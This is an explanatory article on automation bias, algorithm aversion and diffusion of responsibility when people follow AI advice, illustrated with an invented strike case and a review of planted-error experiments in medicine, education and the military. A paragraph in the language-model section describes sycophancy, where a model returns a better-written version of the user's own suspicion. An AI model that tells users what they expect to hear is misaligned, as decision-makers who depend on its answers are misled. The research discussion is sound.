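# Automation bias and responsibility when people take AI advice in high-stakes decisions

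## What automation bias and diffusion of responsibility are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers now look for it in medicine, the courts, public administration and the armed forces. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for an outcome because others share in it. This older idea comes from research on bystanders. Both concepts apply when someone receives a computer's recommendation and then passes the decision to someone else.

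In an invented case, an intelligence analyst asks an AI system whether a warehouse holds rockets. The system answers that it probably does, because heavy trucks arrive between two and four in the morning and the owner has put up a new fence. The analyst turns the answer into a one-page report, a reviewer signs it, and a commander who sees only the signed report orders a strike. The warehouse held flour. The trucks came at night because bakeries start work early, and a photograph in the analyst's file showed a baker's name on two of the vans.

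A sequence like this, from the software developer to the final approver, is a decision chain. The same four steps could end in a refused benefit or a cancelled surgery if a manager replaced the commander.

### Relying too much, too little, or when it suits

The analyst made a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice, by writing "probable" despite having the photograph. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. The analyst would have made one if they had also asked for a list of nearby civilian sites and missed a clinic that was left off the list but easy to find on the town map. Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that seems to be working. The reviewer is complacent, having stopped opening the imagery after months of sound reports. Complacency can go on for a long time without doing any harm.

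Following bad advice is not always bias. If the system had been right 95 times in 100 and the analyst had no other information, trusting it would have been sensible and the flour warehouse would have been bad luck. A charge of automation bias therefore needs a standard: how accurate the advice usually is, and what else the person knew or could easily have found out. Many experiments start with a simpler quantity, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two:

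weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An analyst might first put the chance of rockets at 30 per cent, then see the system's estimate of 80 per cent and settle on 60. The analyst has then moved 30 points across a gap of 50, which gives the advice a weight of 0.6. That weight is too high for a poor adviser and too low for an excellent one, so it cannot show bias on its own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review, which counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then deferred to a wrong output.

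The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. A commander who rejects the system's correct warnings because it once mistook a bus depot for a tank park is showing algorithm aversion.

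*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts the two tendencies as over-compliance and under-compliance, and proposes that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which will dominate. But one person can show both through selective adherence, which means following AI advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and disregarding it when it does not. The phrase appears in the title of a 2022 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions. A commander who is convinced that the district is hostile accepts an output of "rockets" and disregards an output of "flour". That commander's reliance on the system might look moderate when averaged over a year.

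### Cockpits and bystanders

Research on automation bias began with the worry that aids meant to remove human error would create new kinds of it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes four years of work on the problem with Kathleen Mosier. Their experiments used simulated flight tasks in which an aid sometimes stayed silent or gave a wrong instruction. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term as the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is looser: a tendency to over-rely on automation and discount contradictory information. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because experimenters can count errors but have to infer the shortcut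 behind them.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the errors in terms of attention. People doing several tasks have limited attention to divide among them. Manual tasks demand some of it at once, while an automated task that has been running well seems to need none, so people look elsewhere and miss a failure. The review found this effect, called complacency, when people had multiple tasks of this kind. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping because they think both depend on similar processes of attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two more sharply, saying that incorrect advice triggers automation bias while missing advice exposes complacency.

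Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both problems affect experts as much as beginners, that automation bias can affect teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Training may still help in part, since Skitka found that students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors, though no fewer omission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* points out that researchers have since observed automation bias in people with only one task, not just in busy operators, and that the difficulty of verifying the output may itself be a cause. The analyst with the warehouse, for example, could have found it tedious to trace every truck even with the whole afternoon free.

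The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from separate research. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, started from a newspaper report that 38 neighbours had watched a murder in New York without calling the police, and they doubted that apathy was the reason. They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a participant who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. The experimenters varied how many other listeners each student believed were present. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the victim's voice cut out. The share fell to 62 per cent with one other supposed listener and 31 per cent with four.

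Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders in groups help less because each carries only part of the duty to help, expects only part of the blame, and can suppose that someone else is already acting. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Those in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did. People are apparently bad at noticing this effect in themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that simply asks reviewers whether they still feel responsible.

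The victim had more potential helpers in the larger groups. If each of *n* bystanders acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages above, this is about 85 per cent for one bystander, 86 for two and 84 for five. By the time the voice cut out, the victim was no more likely to get help from five bystanders than from one, and in the first minute help was more likely with one or two bystanders than with five.

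This result may not apply directly to the analyst, the reviewer and the commander, although each may well assume that another has looked at the photograph. The groups in the experiment were small (13 students in the smallest and in the largest), the situation was an emergency, and the design deliberately prevented the students from talking to each other. Members of a decision chain act in turn, know each other's duties and can call each other. Skitka's simulated flight task is closer to their situation, and adding a second crew member to it reduced neither kind of error.

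### Five senses of "responsible"

When investigators ask who was responsible for the strike, "responsible" can have at least five meanings. In the causal sense, everyone and everything that contributed to the outcome is responsible. That includes the analyst, whose question led to the report and so to the strike, but also the AI system and the baker who chose to deliver at night, so this sense does little to answer the investigators' question.

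Responsibility can also mean holding a role. Checking reports is the reviewer's job, whether or not the reviewer does it well. Moral blame usually also requires that the person could have known better and could have acted otherwise. If the reviewer had four minutes for each report and no access to the photograph, the reviewer held the role but deserves little blame. The officer who set the four-minute limit deserves more, despite never handling the file. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the observation that people often rubber-stamp a decision an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else.

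Legal liability has its own rules. An employer may owe compensation for what its staff did even when no individual was at fault, and a person who behaved badly may have broken no law. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as unresolved in both philosophy and law. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how responsibility is divided among the people and systems involved.

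Finally, how responsible people feel may not match how responsible they are in the other senses. The commander may feel responsible for a bad outcome even though the decision was reasonable on the evidence, while the reviewer, who skipped the check, may feel untroubled because "the system had it as probable".

Diffusion of responsibility, as defined above, concerns only how responsible people feel, not how much blame they deserve. Three people may each feel a third responsible when two of them deserve all the blame, or when none of them deserves any. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm but no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

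How responsible people feel may affect how carefully they check. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on organisational responsibility, argues that mental shortcuts lead people to assign responsibility for outcomes to the system, which results in automation bias. Some of the cockpit evidence fits this argument. In Skitka's study, participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Both results are correlations, however, and conscientious people might be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. When Mosier and colleagues tried to create accountability experimentally, performance did not change significantly.

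*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* raises the possibility that decision-makers also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A recommendation provides moral cover when someone uses it to lessen their guilt or the blame they expect from others. From the outside, this looks like automation bias, because in both cases the person does what the system recommended. But the motive is different, and the remedy may be too. Better information about the system's errors would help someone who trusts it too much, but would do little for someone who wants an excuse.

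### Why good advice is hard to check

The reviewer stopped opening the imagery because doing so had never revealed a problem. Each check seems to achieve less as the system improves, which makes the reviewer's decision easier to sympathise with. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the system errs once in ten answers, the reviewer finds a mistake for every hour and forty minutes of checking. If the system errs once in 500, finding a mistake takes more than 80 hours, or two working weeks of doing nothing else.

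Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, had already explained why supervision fails under these conditions. She cited vigilance studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer keep watching a source on which very little happened. She remarked that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can likewise sign a report without noticing what it says. Bainbridge also called the task itself impossible, because engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is doing the job properly. But she had in mind an operator who must follow a computer's decisions in real time. A reviewer with a day to spare and a photograph that the system never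 processed is in a better position.

A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if people check it less carefully. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and its reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes, 20 get through. If a more accurate system gets only 10 wrong and a less attentive reviewer catches 2 of them, 8 get through. But if the first reviewer had caught 95 mistakes, only 5 would have got through, and the less accurate system would have been safer. Which case is closer to what happens in real offices is an empirical question.

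*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of American military cadets and the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera to argue that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the finding it quotes is that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Steady accuracy may make people less careful, and a system's accuracy could be steady without being high.

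### What changes with a language model

Most of this research dealt with alarms, gauges and scores. An alarm is either sounding or silent, and operators soon learn how often it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an aid. A risk score is a single number for one fixed question, so a court or hospital can compare a year of scores with what happened afterwards.

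The analyst consulted a language model, which answered the question about the warehouse in prose and gave reasons. The answer would have read just as smoothly if the reasons had been false. *What is Human in Judgment?* observes that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Fluency may also affect how well readers think they have understood. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which fluent assistance was associated with a strong sense of understanding and the least learning.

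The same model will answer questions about rockets, flour prices and drug doses. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that it answers them all in the same voice, and that users who have no procedure for checking answers in a field have little means of judging them. A good record in one field is weak evidence of reliability in another, and the wording doesn't show when the subject has shifted from one the model handles well to one it handles badly.

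The answer also depends on how the user words the question. The same model, given the same file, can reply quite differently to "What is this warehouse used for?" and "Which signs suggest that this warehouse holds rockets?", and the second wording invites a list of signs whatever the building contains. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. A pressure alarm gives the same signal whatever the operator hopes to hear, but an analyst who already suspects rockets may get a better-written version of that suspicion back from a language model. A reviewer who sees only the answer cannot tell how much of it came from the analyst, and asking the same model the same question provides little of a second opinion.

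## Experiments that put errors into the AI's advice

In an office or a hospital, people often learn that advice was wrong only months later, if at all. By then nobody can say what the person who followed it would have decided alone. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. They attach a recommendation to each case, deliberately make some of the recommendations wrong, and count how often people answer incorrectly.

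Some people who get a case wrong after seeing wrong advice would have got it wrong anyway, so measuring the advice's effect requires a comparison. Experimenters can compare people who saw the wrong advice with people who saw none, or compare each person's final answer with their answer before the advice. Many studies instead compare wrong advice with right advice, which gives a larger number because it adds the help from right advice to the harm from wrong advice. If 60 per cent of doctors diagnose a scan correctly on their own, 80 per cent with right advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice, then wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, but comparing it with right advice gives a difference of 40.

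### Flight simulators and mammograms

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had only the instruments in a simulated flight task. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments were always right. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the instruments. An imperfect aid can therefore make people perform worse than they would with no aid.

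According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), the clearest estimate in medicine comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

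The inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for the moderately experienced, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for the very experienced. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of those cases. This fits poorly with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias affects experts as much as beginners, although it supports their view that experts are not immune. The radiologists did not simply copy the AI, since they chose a different category about one time in five when its suggestion was right.

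The radiologists would have misread some of the 12 mammograms without any advice, so the wrong suggestions don't account for the whole 60-point fall. We don't know how many they would have misread, because they never read the images unaided. But it is hard to believe that even inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate only one in five correctly, so the wrong suggestions must have caused many of the errors.

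A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include the missing comparison, and it concerns omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without the system to 39 per cent with it. The study had few readers, and the researchers put more AI errors in the test set than a clinic would see. But a habit of copying answers does not easily explain the drop, because the system had not marked those cancers. The readers apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image showed no cancer.

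*Stuck on Suggestions* reports much lower figures. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image sections, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct first answers at a rate of about 7 per cent, and the paper cites rates of 6 to 11 per cent from earlier studies in other branches of medicine. These figures are compatible with Dratsch's, which count every wrong rating on a case with a wrong suggestion, even if the radiologist would have made the error unaided. The 7 per cent may slightly overstate the AI's influence, since an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer.

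The pathologists also worked on half of the images under time pressure. Hurrying did not make them give up correct answers more often, but the answers they switched to were further from the truth. The AI's help improved their overall performance, so although it caused some new mistakes, it prevented or reduced the size of a larger number of others.

### Wrong answers from a language model

A language model's wrong answers come with reasons, unlike a wrong BI-RADS category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested how such answers affect doctors who know that models make mistakes. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose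 six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

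These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice, so if the whole adjusted loss of 14 points came from the other half, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. The averages also include doctors who did not read the advice and so could not be misled by it. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

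The score is imperfect evidence of automation bias, though, because a wrong suggestion can lower it without convincing anybody. A doctor with twelve and a half minutes per case may spend several of them ruling the suggestion out. The first-choice diagnoses are better evidence, since a doctor who rejects a suggestion after some thought should still name the right disease. As in Dratsch's experiment, the comparison was with good advice, so part of the gap is help that the second group did not get. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy that the same research group has since tried.

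In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The problems came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked without AI, while others could choose whether to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others.

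People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A study that compared only right with wrong advice would have reported a 40-point difference, of which only 15 points were harm. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a mistake. Time pressure affected overall performance, but right advice still raised accuracy and wrong advice still lowered it. The same was true when people were paid for each right answer and given immediate feedback. This pattern was stronger in people who trusted AI more, and weaker in those who enjoy effortful thinking or did better on a measure of reasoning ability.

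Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, and stays in charge of the rest. Shaw attributes cognitive surrender partly to people now being able to consult an AI system at any moment (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

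Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, which shows that they followed it but not how much they thought first. Someone who read the chatbot's reasoning and found it plausible would give the same answer as someone who copied it without reading. Copying is a more likely explanation with these puzzles than it would be in a hospital, because anyone can check a price for the ball in a few seconds by adding the two prices, while a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may have to order a scan. But participants with little at stake have little reason to spend even those few seconds, and paying them in the third experiment only partly solves that problem.

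### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Automation bias is the idea that people give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine. Researchers can test this by giving people the same wrong advice and changing only who it is said to come from. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

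Each teacher saw one piece of a student's work, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers' piece of work, which had four right answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one right answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an algorithm and asked the teachers for their own mark. They then measured how far that mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 was three points off.

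When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if it supposedly came from an algorithm. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.94 points with the colleague label and 1.82 with the algorithm label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

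The label may still affect lenient marks, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes effects as large as the one on harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks. A student with a harsh mark therefore has some reason to worry about who or what proposed it.

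Teachers missed the fair mark by well over a point when the wrong proposed mark was presented as a colleague's, even though the list of right and wrong answers made the fair mark almost obvious. Presenting the wrong mark as an algorithm's added another 0.3 points to the error. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the proposed mark, because no group of teachers marked the work without one. Some may have had their own views on what is fair, since several commented at the end of the survey that a teacher should take account of illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home.

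Goulas and colleagues explain the effect on harsh marks mainly by perceived ability: teachers left a harsh mark standing because they thought the algorithm competent. They asked the teachers to rate the grader on five qualities, and estimate that ratings of ability account for about 73 per cent of the label's effect and ratings of responsibility for about 47 per cent. The total exceeds 100 because the two overlap. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, though by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh. It is difficult to see how a lower opinion of the algorithm could have made teachers defer to it more. The teachers also gave these ratings after the marking, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit what they had just done.

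The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between groups are uncertain, but the results are no evidence that people who are comfortable with technology are more likely to catch its errors.

Other evidence also suggests that incorrect advice does little more harm when it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent. If that is typical, much of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advisers, and a hospital that replaced its AI system with a senior colleague who was wrong equally often would see many of the same mistakes. The practical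 difference would be scale, since a colleague cannot advise on every patient in 400 hospitals.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Two linked studies provide the fullest comparison of human and machine advisers in a military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, a pattern that resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

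Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, but in the five harder ones something completely covered one of the three features.

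After a participant gave a first answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the recommendation was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Some rounds had no recommendation. The researchers counted it as automation bias when a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one that an algorithm had recommended. They counted only the easier rounds, because nobody could have verified the advice in the harder ones.

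The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516). The totals appear to cover every easier round in which an algorithm gave advice, including about half in which the advice was right. Including those rounds would lower both percentages, because they offered no wrong advice to follow. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. The confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, do not overlap.

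Even the adjusted rates include trials in which participants could not have made the error, because their first answer was already wrong and agreed with the advice. In the practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent of answers right and the cadets 77 per cent. If first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, wrong advice made the public give up roughly a third of its right answers and the cadets about a tenth of theirs. This calculation is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the groups differ more than the published rates imply.

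It also makes the public's behaviour look less foolish. Their score of 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers was barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice from a system that, as far as they knew, did better. They had no way of knowing that the researchers had made the advice wrong about half the time.

The study's other main figure is that participants rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials (718 of the public's 1,592 and 229 of the cadets' 516). The paper presents this as evidence that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias, and equally common in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because of the same problem with the totals. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, people "rejected" it in roughly nine out of ten of those, which is far too many to reflect distrust. The paper describes counting only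 trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals match the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include people who had the right answer from the start, heard the algorithm agree, and kept their answer.

The cadets may well have accepted good corrections more readily than the public did. Both groups changed to the right answer in about a tenth of the trials with correct advice, but the cadets probably had fewer wrong answers to correct. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer. Experiments designed to measure the neglect of accurate AI predictions give better evidence on that question.

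Labelling the adviser an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference here too. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with the algorithm and 6.1 per cent with the analyst, while the figures for the public were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. The description of the adviser's testing had a larger effect on the cadets. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public responded almost equally to the two descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). One would want officers to respond as the cadets did, provided that the descriptions they receive in service are true.

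The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of error. But the training was not randomly assigned, and cadets differ from other young people in many ways. They had competed for a place at the academy, and 72 per cent of them were men, against 43 per cent of the public sample. All of them attended one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people had had far more contact with chatbots. The researchers argue that this gap doesn't matter because spotting a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but the decision to trust an algorithm could well depend on how many algorithms a person has used.

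The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but one result suggests that this was not why they followed wrong advice less often. Within the combined sample, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. Only membership of the cadet sample did. Military discipline, ability, motivation or stubbornness could explain the difference as well as education about AI could. The cadets also changed their answers less often whatever the adviser, which by itself would make them less likely to switch to a wrong answer.

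### Deception and unrealistic error rates

All of these experiments randomly assigned, or at least controlled, something about the advice, which is their great strength. When people who get wrong answers from a chatbot do worse than people who work alone, the wrong answers are the cause. Records of past decisions cannot establish this as clearly, because the cases an AI system gets wrong in real work tend to be hard ones that people might also have gotten wrong on their own.

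These experiments use error rates that nobody would tolerate in a working system. The suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the rate of systems in clinical use. The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed recommendations got them in half of their cases, the cadets received wrong advice about half the time, and every one of the Greek teachers saw a wrong mark. Researchers use high rates so that they can observe enough errors in a short experiment. If a system errs once in 200 cases, a radiologist would have to read thousands of mammograms before anyone could estimate how she responds to its errors.

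An unrealistic error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate automation bias. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become suspicious and start checking, so the chance that any one mistake gets past them could be higher in a hospital where mistakes are rare. The older finding that people make more errors with automation that is constantly accurate points in the same direction. What the high rate does distort is the balance of benefit and harm. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives enough information to show how much. With a gain of 25 points when the chatbot was right and a loss of 15 when it was wrong, the average effect of having a chatbot that errs on a share *e* of questions would be:

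change in accuracy = 25 × (1 − *e*) − 15 × *e*

This equals zero when *e* is 0.625. On these figures, people would be better off without the chatbot only if it were wrong on more than five questions in eight. If it were wrong on one in ten, they would gain 21 points. The calculation assumes that people consult and follow the chatbot equally often whatever its error rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, although a doctor's missing one cancer would outweigh getting ten more minor diagnoses right.

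The effect also depends on the kind of error. If a researcher plants a mistake in an easy case, the effect is large because people would have avoided the mistake on their own. A real system might fail mostly on blurred images that human readers also misread, so its errors would do less additional harm. But real errors may also be more convincing than invented ones. Goulas and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o mark the same exercises and checked that its mistakes resembled the ones they had planted. The eye-tracking study of British screening readers used prompts from an actual detection system, and the readers still missed cancers that they had found without it.

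These experiments also require deception. A participant who knew that 12 of the 40 suggestions were false would check all of them more carefully, so researchers have to conceal the errors, and they usually also have to give people some reason to trust the advice. Dratsch's team presented their suggestions as the output of a new product and made the first ten correct. The West Point researchers told some participants that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing, when chance decided whether it was right. People who believed these assurances were behaving reasonably. The experiments show that false assurances win people's trust, which matters because hospitals and armies also buy systems based on what suppliers tell them.

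Deception can also push the results the other way. Some participants in a university study guess that there is a trick and look for it, while others may assume that researchers would not give them a broken tool. Neither group is responsible for a real outcome. The radiologists who chose wrong categories in Dratsch's experiment left no patient untreated, and the cadets' errors put no airliner at risk. It is unclear whether real stakes make people check more, because high-stakes decisions often come with longer queues, less time and a greater wish to share the decision with the tool.

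*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not. If doctors were copying the assessments, the two sets of notes should have differed. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

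That evidence comes from real patients and is reassuring about wholesale copying. But notes can look alike on average even if the doctors accepted a few wrong assessments among hundreds of sound ones. Finding those few requires knowing which assessments were wrong. Laboratory researchers know because they wrote the errors themselves, but no ethics committee would let them do that to patients in a clinic.

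## Experiments that compare people with an ideal user of advice

An experiment with planted errors shows how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether people gave the advice more weight than it deserved. To test that, researchers give people genuine predictions from an AI system whose accuracy they have measured. They then compare people's answers with those of an ideal user, who combines all the evidence according to Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

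### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that a doctor thinks, from a patient's symptoms, that the chance of pneumonia is 20 per cent. An AI system then reads the chest X-ray and flags it. The system flags 80 per cent of patients who have pneumonia and 10 per cent of those who don't. With *D* for the disease and *F* for the flag, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the patient has pneumonia and the probability that the patient does not:

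P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

P(not D | F) = P(F | not D) × P(not D) / P(F)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one gets rid of P(F), which is awkward to work out, and leaves a rule about odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × P(F | D) / P(F | not D)

The fraction at the end, here 80/10 or 8, is the strength of the advice, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the doctor's original odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, by 8 gives 8 to 4, a probability of 67 per cent. If the system had not flagged the X-ray, the strength would have been 20/90, which divides the odds by 4.5 to give 1 to 18, a probability of about 5 per cent. A flag from this system therefore changes the odds by a larger factor than the lack of one.

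A doctor who follows the rule perfectly and treats every such patient for pneumonia will still be wrong about one in three of them.

### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a quantity, the weight of advice has an ideal value too. Suppose the person and the adviser are equally accurate, each with an average squared error of σ², and their errors are unrelated. Giving the advice a weight of *w* then produces an average squared error of (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²σ², which is smallest when *w* is 0.5. The ideal weight is higher if the adviser is more accurate than the person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate.

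In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164. People who believed that an algorithm had produced the estimate moved an average of 45% of the way toward it, which would take a first guess of 143 pounds to 152. Those who believed it was other people's average guess moved 30% of the way, which would take the same first guess to 149. Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". They also asked 199 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

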